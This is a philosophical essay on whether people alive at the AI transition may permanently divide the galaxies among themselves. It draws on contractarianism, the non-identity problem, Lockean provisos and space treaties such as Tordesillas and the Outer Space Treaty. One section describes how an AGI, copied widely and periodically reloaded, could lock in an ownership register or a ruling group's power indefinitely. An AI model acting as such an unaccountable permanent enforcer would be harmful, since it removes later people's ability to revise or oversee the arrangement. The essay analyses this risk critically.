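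Someone might also deny that later beings are a separate group. If humanity is a single people that lasts through time, an earlier part of it may bind a later part, just as a mortgage someone takes out at 30 still binds them at 50. Gosseries, in *Sovereignty across living generations*, contrasts this idea of a multi-generational people with a serial view, on which each living generation is sovereign in its turn. But the idea also creates a problem for the division. If later beings belong to the same people, those alive at the AI transition are a tiny fraction of it, and it is hard to see how they could speak for the rest.

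### Rules that enable

Stephen Holmes argued against Jefferson and Paine that inherited rules can make people freer. Rules of grammar restrict what we can say, but without them we could hardly say anything. Similarly, a constitution that fixes how to hold elections saves each generation from inventing a procedure before it can decide anything. Without inherited rules, a generation would have no agreed way to choose that procedure.

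This argument works well for rules about how to decide, such as a rule for settling disputes between star systems, but it is less convincing for a rule about who owns each system. Clear titles let people plan and trade, but they mostly benefit the owners, and someone born after every star has an owner would benefit mainly as a tenant.

Holmes's point also raises a problem for people who want to protect later beings. Gosseries describes constitutions as double-edged in *Constitutions and Future Generations*. The more firmly a rule protects later generations from earlier ones, the more it restricts what later generations can choose. A permanent ban on owning more than one galaxy would bind people a million years from now, who might have good reason to drop it. Albert (2017), in *Constitutional Handcuffs*, compares the power to amend a constitution to a key that lets citizens out of their handcuffs.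 A ban that could be amended would need much less authority behind it, but whoever had the power to amend it could also abolish the protection.

### Owing one's existence to the arrangement

The division would also affect who comes to exist, which raises the non-identity problem that Derek Parfit and Thomas Schwartz described in the 1970s. Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, explains why so many decisions have this effect. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a month later, their child would have been someone else. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, and even going for a walk can change when a couple conceives.

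An agreement dividing the galaxies would determine who settles where and which digital minds are created, so within a few generations nearly everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed under a different division. A woman born in the Andromeda galaxy ten million years after the agreement might own nothing and rent her energy from the heirs of the original owner. Under a fairer division she would not have been born. If harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and her life is worth living, the agreement has not harmed her.

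Her complaint about authority does not depend on this comparison. A man whose grandparents met only because slave traders took them to the same plantation owes his existence to slavery, but that gives the planter's heirs no authority over him. Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, argues more generally that we can wrong future people without harming them, because they will have rights. Finneron-Burns also thinks that Scanlon's contractualism avoids the non-identity problem.

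The woman's complaint may also be about the present, if she is only asking the current owner to stop enforcing the title. Cancelling the title today would not remove anyone who already exists. If she said instead that the parties should have agreed on something else, she would be asking for a history in which she never existed.

The non-identity problem still complicates the legitimacy objection. Who will exist depends on what the parties decide, so before they decide there is no definite set of people whose consent is missing, and it is hard to say who should have had a vote. The problem is less serious for the demand that whoever comes to exist should be able to revise the terms, since that demand doesn't require knowing in advance who they will be.

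### Whom a justification is owed to

A contractarian will answer that the parties owe a justification only to one another, since later beings have no leverage. Anyone who asks what gives the parties authority over the woman in Andromeda assumes that she has standing, which she lacks under the theory.

This answer is consistent, but it weakens the owners' position more than it may seem to. If the woman is not a party to the agreement, it gives her no duties either. In Hobbes's terms, she and the owner are still in the condition where nothing is unjust and things belong to whoever can keep them. If she and her neighbours disabled his machines and took the star, he could not complain of injustice. So the contractarian can defend the owners' freedom to take the endowment, but not a right that obliges later beings to respect their ownership. An owner who wants that respect has to offer later beings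 something in return, which would make them parties to an agreement.

So both sides can agree that the living have no authority over later beings, but still disagree about whether it is wrong to exercise power without authority. The contractarian sees no wrong, because no agreement forbids it. The critic thinks that having power over people creates the need to justify oneself to them. Forster (2019), for example, argues in *Rawlsian Justice* that our duties to others are greatest when they are weak and vulnerable to us, and that future people are at least as vulnerable to us as our own children.

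At this point the argument repeats the dispute between contractarians and contractualists about whether claims depend on power. The legitimacy objection won't persuade a committed contractarian. It is stronger against someone who wants the division to bind later beings, or who says that universal consent makes it legitimate, because mutual advantage can't support either claim.

### What governments have promised

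Governments do not usually say in public that the unborn have no standing. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. Member states promised to take the needs and interests of later generations into account in their decisions, though the declaration is not legally binding. The Assembly also took note of a proposal for a UN envoy for future generations and scheduled a review of the declaration for its session opening in September 2028.

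Since then, the European Commission has made one of its members responsible for fairness between generations. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which is also non-binding, the International Court of Justice wrote that states should have due regard for the interests of future generations when they carry out their existing obligations.

These promises are weak evidence of what governments would do if a galaxy were at stake, because governments have so far given up very little for them. Israel created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not appoint another when the first one's term ended five years later. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and merged the post into a general ombudsman's office a few years later. In the Pact for the Future, governments also agreed to discuss new frameworks for space resources, but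 neither the Pact nor the declaration reserves any of those resources for people who do not yet exist.

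## Telling influence on the future from permanent appropriation of it

A defender of the division can answer the legitimacy objection by noting that every generation shapes its successors without asking them. Nobody now alive had a say in where the Romans put London or whether English has irregular verbs. If shaping later people's lives isn't wrong in itself, the defender may say, then neither is deciding who will own the galaxies.

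The defence is right that we can't avoid influencing later people, but this shows only that some ways of influencing them are permissible. Parents can't raise a child without teaching it some language, and a generation that built nothing would still affect what its successors inherited. A principle that forbade all influence on later people would forbid having children. But we influence a friend whenever we talk to him, and that doesn't make it acceptable to drug him.

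Appropriation means taking exclusive and lasting control of a resource, rather than just using or affecting it. Five factors, each a matter of degree, help distinguish appropriation from use or influence.

### What separates taking from affecting

A child who learns Welsh from her parents can learn Spanish later, and her grandchildren may speak neither. If her parents could fix a constitution forever, with machines to enforce it, their descendants could not change it. Reversibility therefore matters, and the practical test is how hard it would be for later people to undo what earlier people did. But some ordinary uses of resources, such as burning a log, are irreversible too, so a permanent effect is not enough to make something an appropriation.

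Irreversible influence on the future is permanent appropriation only if it also keeps other people out. Whoever first proved Pythagoras's theorem has influenced every later surveyor, and nobody can undo that. Hardly anyone minds, because one person's use of a theorem leaves it available to everyone else. An astronomer who maps a galaxy also leaves it available to others, while an owner who defends it keeps them out.

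How much someone takes relative to what they can use also matters. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, containing at least 10²¹ stars, an average of at least 50 billion each. He puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts, and the Sun produces more than 30 trillion times as much. A family that settled one star system would have far more energy than it could use in any ordinary way, but would leave almost every other star alone. Someone with an enforceable title to a million galaxies would control at least 50 million billion stars.

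How much people want is a poor measure of how much they use, though. A person who wants to turn every galaxy into computers could say that he uses all of them, so under this criterion people could claim more by wanting more. A better question would be what he could use if everyone else had a similar allowance, but that assumes "everyone else" includes later people.

The defence from necessity is easiest to accept when a decision can't wait. The first settlers on a planet have to choose where to build and what rules to live by before their great-grandchildren can give an opinion. But nobody has to decide this century who will own a galaxy that no probe can reach for a billion years, unless waiting would mean losing it.

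Intent matters because people who want a particular outcome will act to protect it, whereas accidental effects don't adapt to people's efforts to avoid them. Suppose two donors each set up a library. One leaves the choice of books to whoever runs it, while the other pays guards to remove any book that criticises his religion. The first donor may end up with more influence, but readers can escape it by reading something else. If readers try to escape the second donor's influence by bringing in critical books, his guards will remove those too.

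| | Teaching a child a language | Fixing a constitution for ever | Settling one star system | Holding enforceable title to a million galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can later people undo it? | Mostly | No | At some cost | Not if machines defend it |
| Does it keep others out? | No | Yes, from making law | Yes, from one star | Yes, from a million galaxies |
| Does it exceed the holder's own use? | No | Yes, it governs people long after the founders die | Yes, by today's standards | Yes, enormously |
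| Must someone decide now? | Yes | No, an amendable one would do | Often | Only if a rival is close |
| Does the holder aim to control successors? | Rarely | Yes | Not usually | Usually |

These criteria distinguish appropriation from influence, but they don't determine whether an act is wrong. A generation that carelessly poisoned an ocean would do more harm than one that fenced off a small moon, though only the second would have appropriated anything. But permanent ownership of everything within reach is an extreme case of appropriation on nearly every criterion.

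Property rights could reflect this distinction. Dennis (2014) proposes revised property rights in which each generation has an equal claim to natural resources. Owners could affect those resources and have some exclusive use of them, but would have no right to waste, destroy or modify them at will. Under such rules, a settler could warm her house with a star's light without acquiring the star permanently.

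### Leaving enough for people not yet born

This idea has an earlier form in John Locke's proviso that people who appropriate land leave "enough, and as good" for others. Locke saw little danger of land running out. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes his remark that the world had enough land for double its inhabitants, and points out that the population has since doubled many times over. It argues that the proviso should protect the earth's future inhabitants as well as its present ones. Similarly, Schmidtz, in *Institution of Property*, thinks an appropriation has a more compelling defence if enough remains for later generations.

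But a strict version of the proviso would forbid anyone from taking anything. Suppose there are 100 stars and settlers keep arriving. Taking the last star leaves none for the next arrival, so the proviso forbids it. Taking the 99th star then leaves none that anyone else may take, so that is forbidden too. The same reasoning rules out every earlier claim, back to the first.

Robert Nozick described this regress in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and adopted a weaker requirement. Under it, owners may end other people's chances to appropriate something as long as those people are no worse off overall than if it had stayed unowned and free to use. He thought a system of private property usually met this condition because it made people more productive. The main exception is control of something essential. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever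 he likes, even though the drought isn't his fault. Similarly, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a castaway to leave.

The woman in Andromeda rents her energy from the original owner's heirs. Nozick's version would probably stop them from cutting off her supply or charging her a ruinous price, but it would not obviously entitle her to a star.

Gauthier's version gives a different result, because it forbids bettering one's own position *by* worsening someone else's. In his example, people upstream dump waste in a river and kill the fish that people downstream depend on. The people upstream would gain just as much from getting rid of their waste if nobody lived downstream, so the dumping alone doesn't violate the proviso. Sauvé (1995), in *Gauthier, Property Rights, and Future Generations*, adds that on this reasoning, someone who poisoned a river could inadvertently kill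 a neighbour without committing a moral wrong.

A generation that burned up a star for its own purposes would be in the same position as the people upstream. It would gain as much if nobody came later, so it would not violate Gauthier's proviso, however little it left. An owner who fenced off a star to charge rent would violate it, because he can profit only if other people arrive and he keeps them out. The proviso therefore restricts exclusion far more than depletion.

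*Liberties, Not Rights* draws a similar conclusion about Gauthier's theory of property. It argues that he fails to derive property rights from the proviso, and that his principles instead give people extensive liberties to use physical materials but relatively few rights against interference. If so, the living may settle the stars and use their energy, but later beings have no general duty to stay away from those stars.

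Sauvé thinks Gauthier's property rights also fail to protect later people from resource depletion. He observes that Gauthier measures a society's advancement by its material well-being, breadth of opportunity, average lifespan and population density, but not by whether it can sustain its standard of living. Gauthier gave three arguments that a community founded on his theory would find depletion unreasonable. Sauvé rejects all three and concludes that just and rational resource policies, if there are any, would need a substantially different conception of property.

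Sauvé points out in a note that Gauthier restricts monopolies only when people first acquire or inherit property, so the restriction doesn't clearly apply if market forces use up a resource until only one owner is left. A first division of space could therefore give a million people a galaxy each and satisfy the rule, even if most of them squandered theirs and everyone born later had to buy from one remaining seller.

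Wolf (1995), in *Contemporary property rights, Lockean provisos, and the interests of future generations*, argues that the interests of future generations sometimes take precedence over the claims of present owners. He examines how people acquire defensible rights to natural resources and when harm to others becomes unacceptable. The owner of a mine or a field can argue with some force that finding the resource and making it usable gives him a stronger claim than merely getting there first would. That argument has very little force for a galaxy that nobody has visited.

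### What a later person would otherwise have had

Whether the heirs have left the woman in Andromeda "enough" depends on what we compare her position to. Suppose she owns no stars but rents 15 kilowatts. Ord's figure for humanity's power use works out at about 1.5 kilowatts per person today, so she has ten times the present average.

| Baseline | What it would give her | Do the heirs meet it? |
|---|---|---|
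| An untouched universe | Freedom to use any star she can reach | No |
| The share of a person who made the division | 2.5 galaxies (20 billion among 8 billion people) | No |
| The share of a typical person before the AI transition | 1.5 kilowatts | Yes, ten times over |
| Non-existence | Nothing | Yes, if her life is worth living |

Non-existence is the least demanding of these baselines. As the non-identity problem suggests, a different division would probably have meant she was never born. But if non-existence were the right baseline, the heirs could cut her supply to almost nothing and still satisfy the proviso, so long as her life remained worth living. The proviso would then be of little use as a limit on what owners may take.

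The result of using a typical earlier share, which sounds more reasonable, depends almost entirely on which earlier people we choose. If they are the people who made the division, the heirs owe her 2.5 galaxies. If they are people like us, one star like the Sun could supply the required 1.5 kilowatts to more than 10²³ people. The living could then take every other star and truthfully say that nobody would be poorer than we are. A landlord who seized a continent could offer the same defence if his tenants lived better than medieval peasants.

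An untouched universe seems to be the baseline that best fits Locke's idea, since neither the heirs nor their ancestors made the stars, but it needs some adjustment. Cosmic expansion would have put many galaxies out of a later person's reach whatever anyone did, so the heirs aren't responsible for that loss. She may also owe something for the machines that let her reach the rest, as Madison's argument implies. The baseline can't guarantee her a fixed number of stars, because it doesn't specify how many other people would be using them. It can preserve her freedom to use what others aren't using, which a permanent title takes away.

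*Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* considers the view that people may appropriate unowned resources without anyone's consent, perhaps only if they compensate others. But the amount owed depends on the baseline chosen, so the heirs might owe her the value of several galaxies, 1.5 kilowatts or nothing.

A self-interested owner will prefer the baseline that demands the least of him, so the proviso can protect her only if someone has a reason to choose a more demanding baseline on her behalf.

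### How AI could make control last

Many past rulers wanted permanent control but failed to get it. They died, their heirs wanted different things, and inventions or foreign armies disrupted the systems they had set up. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove many of these obstacles. For example, digital rulers need not die, and designers could choose the values of the next generation.

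MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in feature can therefore still change, but only within a narrow range.

Their method could enforce a register of who owns which star. A government would train an AGI to understand the register and want to enforce it. The government would then design its military and police machines to obey the register and consult the AGI in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all. The working copies might change as they learned, so the government would sometimes reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that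 could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the Constitution means.

Two rival powers could also bind each other with an AI-enforced treaty, so this kind of permanence doesn't require a world government. Each side would have to verify that all of the other side's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. That would require a very good understanding of how an AI's weights determine its behaviour, which MacAskill thinks is possible in principle.

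In space, ownership might last even without a treaty. MacAskill notes that if defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, whoever takes it first can keep it indefinitely. Owners could still trade or give stars away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one. Under a rule of finders keepers, the groups with the most power when settlement began would keep that power, and an auction could likewise let the richest bidders keep their wealth.

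A group could gain permanent control in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their position for ten years, then use that time to secure it for another twenty, and then for another forty. The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone has the technology to enforce a register for a million years.

This is far from certain. Defenders have had the advantage before, with castles and later with trenches, and attackers eventually overcame it. MacAskill replies that invention could slow or stop once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. We don't know whether defenders will have the advantage at that point, and a register that looks permanent now could fail in its first serious war.

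The size of the universe creates another problem. Ord points out that a spacecraft travelling at the speed of light could reach places 16.5 billion light years away, but could return, or send a message home, only from the first half of that distance. More generally, if a craft keeps up a constant fraction f of light speed, the share of the reachable volume from which it can still send a message home is:

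share = 1 / (1 + f)³

If people expand at about 26% of light speed, only half of the space they settle can ever send a signal back. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) identifies this speed as the limit above which most of the settled space can never do so. At close to light speed, only an eighth can.

An owner who stayed on Earth would therefore never receive anything from most of her galaxies, not even news. She could send instructions for a time, but she would never learn whether anyone followed them. Her title to those galaxies could not serve her own consumption, but it could still determine what happened to other people. Living people who later regretted the division would face the same limit. To let later beings revise the terms, they would have to build that ability into the probes before launch.

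### The price of waiting

The living might say that they can't afford to wait, because expansion is constantly carrying galaxies out of reach. This is true, but the losses are tiny in proportion. The radius of the region we can affect shrinks by about one light year per year, measured on a scale that factors out the expansion of space. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about:

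3 / 16.5 billion = 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. If eight billion people each owned an equal share, each would lose roughly 19 stars a year out of at least 125 billion.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
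| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

Ord finds that these percentages hardly change for spacecraft travelling at between 2% and 100% of light speed. Slower craft reach far fewer galaxies, but lose about the same proportion by waiting. The figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If it doesn't, the limits may not apply.

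Three galaxies is still an enormous amount to lose, and someone who thinks every star could support happy lives will regret each one. But Ord argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success, or the quality of what people did in each galaxy, by even one part in 5 billion. Spending a century deciding who should own the galaxies would mean losing around 300 of the 20 billion, and a century of thought would very likely improve the decision by a larger fraction than that.

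The risk that a rival seizes everything is a much stronger reason to hurry than cosmic expansion. If that risk is 1 in 10,000 each year, the expected annual loss to everyone else is 500,000 times the loss from expansion. The threat could also arrive quickly. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every other reachable galaxy. Collecting that much energy would require an enormous space industry, but one country or company might be able to build it after an AI-driven boom.

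Access to space is already unequal. A Forethought podcast discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, whether the country could use that lead to lock its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back.

But a galaxy that a rival takes still exists, and who owns it makes no difference to later beings if neither the rival nor the present parties would leave them anything. The necessity defence helps later beings only if the present parties would treat them better than the rival would.

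Suppose an immediate permanent division would reserve 1% of the endowment for later beings. A century-long truce might lead to an agreement that reserved 50%, but if a rival broke the truce, later beings would get nothing. (All three figures are invented.) Waiting is better for later beings unless the chance of a breach is above 98%. But it is worse for each of the eight billion people now alive, even if no rival exists, because each would get nearly 2.5 galaxies now and only 1.25 after a successful truce. So dividing everything now may serve the interests of the people who say it is necessary, even when later beings would do better if they waited.

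A permanent division also may do little to stop the rival. Someone willing to break a truce could ignore a register of titles too, unless the owners had already occupied their stars and could defend them. Even at light speed, craft would need about 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within range. Until the owners arrived, protecting those galaxies would depend on controlling who can launch, which a temporary ban on launches would also require.

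### Leaving the galaxies without owners

Refusing to allocate anything is also a choice with lasting effects. If no rule forbids taking stars, whoever reaches them first will probably keep them, which favours unscrupulous actors with the best rockets. A cautious country that stayed out of the race would not keep options open for the future, because a less cautious one could take the stars it left alone.

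An open race could waste resources too. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that competition would push settlers to use more and more of what they found for further settlement, which he calls burning the cosmic commons. *Space races* examines whether using up so much on expansion would be rational for a civilisation, or whether even a very aggressive one would leave significant resources behind. If Hanson is right, later beings could inherit less if nobody owned the resources than if owners had some reason to conserve them.

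People who want to keep the galaxies available have to stop others from taking them, which is also a way of controlling the future. But a temporary ban is quite different from a permanent title on the five criteria. Later people could lift the ban, it would apply to everyone equally, and nobody would gain stars by enforcing it. The danger lies with the enforcer, because a country strong enough to stop every launch could easily exempt its own probes, and an AGI that enforced the ban forever would make it irreversible too.

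Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, suggests several limited restrictions. A treaty could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for scientific purposes. The treaty could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's, so governments could agree to it while the subject still seemed remote. MacAskill also wants to delay large-scale extraction within the solar system. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that claimed most of it could outgrow all the others without fighting them.

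He recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. The limit could be a number of years, such as 20, or a certain amount of computation performed. Measuring by computation might suit a society of digital minds, who could experience centuries in a single calendar year.

Temporary terms can also appeal to self-interested parties. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought them into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary. A state that expects to be stronger in twenty years has a similar reason to prefer a temporary agreement to a permanent division of the stars.

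Each renewal would also let people born since the last one bargain for a share, if they still had some leverage and nobody had already occupied the stars.

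## Comparing earlier divisions of unclaimed territory

States have made rules before for places that none of them controlled. In 1494, Spain and Portugal divided the lands they expected to find across the Atlantic. In 1967, the space powers agreed that no country may claim the Moon as its territory. A 1979 UN treaty declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but few countries ratified it. These agreements give some evidence on whether self-interested parties leave anything for people who take no part in the bargaining.

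### Spain and Portugal in 1494

Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Ferdinand and Isabella, who had sent him, claimed the islands he had found. King John II of Portugal claimed them too, because an earlier treaty and a papal bull had given Portugal the lands south of the Canary Islands. He told Ferdinand and Isabella he was preparing a fleet. That May, Pope Alexander VI gave Spain everything west of a line 100 leagues beyond the Azores and Cape Verde Islands, except land already under Christian rule.

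Spain and Portugal might have fought at sea without an agreement. According to the World History Encyclopedia, Spain had the potential riches of the Americas and Portugal had the stronger navy. They also wanted partly different things, since King John of Portugal cared most about the route around Africa to India. On 7 June 1494, 15 months after Columbus's return, they signed a treaty at Tordesillas that put the line between their claims 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal's fleet had probably helped to move the line 270 leagues west, which also gave Portugal a claim to Brazil.

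In Teaching Legal History's English text of the *Treaty of Tordesillas*, the lands on each side of the dividing line "pertain forever" to one crown and its successors. Each crown promised not to send ships across the line to explore, trade or conquer, and promised to hand over anything it found there by accident. The negotiators also swore not to ask the pope to release them from the agreement.

Spain and Portugal knew very little about what they were dividing in the Treaty of Tordesillas. Columbus was away on his second voyage and might already have found land, so they agreed that Spain would keep any land its ships discovered by 20 June in the outermost 120 leagues on Portugal's side of the line, and Portugal would get any found there later. They also planned a joint voyage to measure the line but never made it. The treaty didn't define a league or specify which of the Cape Verde Islands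 to measure from, and later experts' estimates of where the line crossed Brazil differed by about five degrees of longitude, or over 500 kilometres.

Millions of people already lived on the land, which was unclaimed only from a European point of view. The treaty's four numbered articles give these people no rights but allow for expeditions of "discovery, conquest, and trade", so the negotiators evidently expected to find people to conquer. Teaching material from the City University of New York links the treaty to the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers gave themselves the right to claim sovereignty over land where non-Christians lived. North American courts were still relying on that doctrine in the nineteenth century.

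France, England and the Netherlands had no part in the treaty either, and they ignored the line once they had the ships to do so. Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* recounts that Francis I of France demanded to see "Adam's will", which supposedly excluded him from the inheritance.

Spain and Portugal mostly respected the treaty, but Portuguese settlers pushed far west of the line in Brazil, and Spain did not stop them. In 1529 Spain gave up its claim to the Moluccas, the islands where Europe's cloves came from, for 350,000 ducats. The two crowns also drew a line in Asia, and Spain later colonised the Philippines even though they were on Portugal's side of it. In 1750 the two crowns agreed that the Tordesillas line, which was meant to last forever, was void after 256 years.

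### A warning for negotiators in the AI transition

A 2026 essay, *carving up the future*, treats the Treaty of Tordesillas as a warning about AI. It points out that Spain and Portugal partitioned the Americas without maps, before people agreed that Columbus had found a new continent. During the AI transition, powerful groups might settle the long-term future with just as little knowledge and even more quickly (a footnote suggests "15 days rather than 15 months"). This could happen at an international convention, in a secret deal between AI companies and the US government, or when companies hand control to their own AI systems.

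The essay recommends drafting principles now, because hurried negotiators tend to borrow whatever text is available. It also proposes a list of outcomes that nearly everyone would want to rule out, such as rule by immortal sadistic dictators.

The comparison works well for haste and ignorance but is less convincing for permanence. Spain and Portugal signed quickly but needed centuries to occupy what they had claimed, and people crossed the line wherever they had the means and a reason to. It is also unclear how much the agreement itself harmed the inhabitants, since one or both crowns would almost certainly have invaded even if the talks had failed.

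### Why two rivals gave up their claims to the Moon

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to the Moon, and neither could be sure of winning. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, they agreed that neither would own any of the Moon, instead of agreeing on a dividing line as Spain and Portugal had.

*Common Heritage as Public Trust*, a law review article about resources beyond national borders, quotes Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". Under Article II, outer space, including the Moon, is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. More than 110 countries have ratified the treaty, according to IBTimes Australia's *Who Owns the Moon?*.

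A simple model with invented figures shows why banning ownership of the Moon could suit both rivals. Suppose each government would gain 10 from owning the Moon but lose 20 if the other owned it. The loss is larger because a rival could use the territory for military purposes, whereas nobody yet knew how to make money there. Each would also lose 3 by racing to claim it. If both are equally likely to win, each can expect 5 − 10 − 3, or −8, from racing. If they split the Moon equally, each gets half the gain and half the loss, or −5. If they ban ownership, each gets 0.

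More generally, let G be the gain from owning the territory, L the loss if the rival owns it, c the cost of racing and p a government's chance of winning. It does better under a ban than in a race when:

p < (L + c) / (G + L)

With these figures, the ban is better for any government whose chance of winning is below 77%. So even a country that thought it was ahead could have a selfish reason to sign.

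The result changes if the territory becomes valuable. Suppose mining raises the gain from 10 to 60.

| What the rivals do | Each side's payoff when G = 10 | Each side's payoff when G = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Race at even odds | −8 | 17 |
| Split the territory equally | −5 | 20 |
| Ban ownership | 0 | 0 |

Now both sides would prefer an equal split to a ban. In this model, a ban beats an equal split only when each side would lose more from the other's ownership than it would gain from its own. If the loss from a rival's ownership also rose above 60, the ban would again be best.

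Real governments had other motives too. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson warned against "a new form of colonial competition" over the seabed, and the same worry applied to space. A ban was also simpler to negotiate, because nobody had to draw boundaries in places they barely knew.

Countries without rockets could join the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, and Article I requires states to use space for the benefit of all countries. Nobody represented future beings, and the treaty doesn't mention them. It still helped them, because a Moon that nobody owned in 1967 was available to people born later. Any party can also withdraw on a year's notice, so the treaty leaves later governments much freer than the Treaty of Tordesillas was meant to leave them.

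The treaty's ban on national claims has lasted 59 years. In September 2026 President Trump posted "The Moon Is Ours" on social media, but Hindustan Times' *No country owns the Moon* explains that planting a flag or building a base does not give a country sovereignty there. It is hard to tell how much of this record is due to the treaty, because until recently nobody could have done much with lunar territory.

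### The agreement that asked for a share

The more ambitious Moon Agreement of 1979 requires due regard for the interests of "present and future generations" (Article 4) and declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" (Article 11). According to Hindustan Times, the agreement forbids any country or company to own resources still in the ground. An international body would manage mining and share the benefits fairly among all countries.

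The Moon Agreement has only 17 parties, according to Antena 3's *Cine deține Luna?*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times article. The United States, the Soviet Union and China stayed out because they did not want to share their technology or future profits. *Common Heritage as Public Trust* likewise attributes the agreement's failure to fears of redistribution.

A mutual-advantage theorist would have predicted that the space powers would stay out of the 1979 Moon Agreement. They could already use the Moon under the 1967 treaty, and countries without rockets could neither help them nor stop them. Joining would have meant promising to share any future profit and getting almost nothing in return. Future generations had even less to offer. The clause about them was so vague that it would have required little of the space powers, but it came in the same agreement as profit-sharing, which would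 have required more.

Another explanation is that the Moon's resources weren't valuable enough to justify the effort of a settlement. Bleddyn Bowen, a professor of astropolitics whom Antena 3 quotes, points to their uncertain quantities and the lack of an affordable way to extract them. But distance can also make agreement easier, because, as 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests, governments care so little about very distant gains that they may give them up to look cooperative. It admits that this may not hold in practice.

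The Outer Space Treaty fits that suggestion better than the Moon Agreement does. In 1979 lunar mining was decades away, but the space powers still refused to share its benefits. Perhaps governments will give up a distant gain if their rivals do the same, but not if they have to give it to outsiders.

### Ownership by stages

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty doesn't clearly settle whether someone who digs up lunar ice may own it. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell resources they recover from space but disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. 80,000 Hours notes that Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates later adopted their own space-mining laws. Luxembourg hoped to attract foreign companies, so governments now have some incentive to compete by offering generous property rights.

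In 2020 the United States and seven other countries launched the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. Signatories accept that extracting resources does not in itself amount to national appropriation, and they accept "safety zones" around lunar operations, meant to prevent interference. *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* explains that the principles apply only to governments' civil activities. Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October 2026, according to NASA.

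The Accords have attracted more than four times as many countries as the Moon Agreement because they don't require anyone to share profits and they offer smaller countries a closer relationship with NASA. According to IBTimes Australia, critics say that the Accords favour American commercial interests, bypass the UN, and in effect let countries claim lunar resources against the spirit of the 1967 treaty.

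Marginal Revolution's *Moonsteading* (2026) predicts that ownership will continue to grow by stages, with "development first, title later". Ownership of extracted resources is already widely accepted. Exclusive operating zones would come next, then long concessions, and then saleable rights around fixed infrastructure.

Even with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty in force, a company that could keep everyone else away from a good deposit of lunar polar ice for fifty years would have most of the benefits of owning it. Later people might still have a legal right to use the Moon, but few useful places would be left for them to use.

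The United States and China both plan permanent bases near the lunar south pole, and NASA's roughly $20 billion programme aims to finish its outpost by 2032. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*, one delegation at a 2026 UN meeting on space law, apparently the American one, said that no further binding agreements were needed. Luxembourg told the meeting that it was strongly committed to a working group on the law of space resources. A country that expects to arrive first has a reason to prefer the existing rules, though it may also sincerely think they are adequate.

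Others want stricter rules before mining begins. Pultarova (2026), in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*, reports that researchers are calling for a moratorium on industrial exploitation because moving too fast could do irreversible damage. Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* argues for agreeing on rules before anyone draws the first perimeter.

### How far the comparison goes

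Absent people did best under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, when each rival had reason to fear being shut out. Contenders agree to share before they know who will win for the same reason. Under the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas and the 1979 Moon Agreement, protecting outsiders would have required powerful states to give up something they wanted, and they refused.

If the pattern holds, later beings can't rely on a second Outer Space Treaty. Rivals who wanted galaxies for their own projects would be in the situation described in the table's right-hand column, where a division suits both better than a ban. They might still choose a ban if they feared each other enough.

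But three agreements are a small sample, and they aren't independent. The 1979 agreement built on the 1967 treaty, whose negotiators knew the history of colonial rivalry. We also can't tell from the Outer Space Treaty how much self-interest mattered. Many colonies had recently become independent, and some governments opposed a new scramble for territory on principle, so principle and self-interest both favored the ban. The Moon Agreement is a better test because principle and self-interest conflicted for the space powers, but it is a single case.

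The people absent from Tordesillas also differ from the unborn because they were alive and some could resist. The Mapuche of southern Chile fought the Spanish so effectively that in 1641 Spain made peace with them and accepted the Biobío River as a frontier. They had no say in 1494, but they later became a party to an agreement because they could harm Spain. Later beings can't harm the people who make the original division. So if those people act only from self-interest, the unborn may fare even worse than the people of the Americas did.

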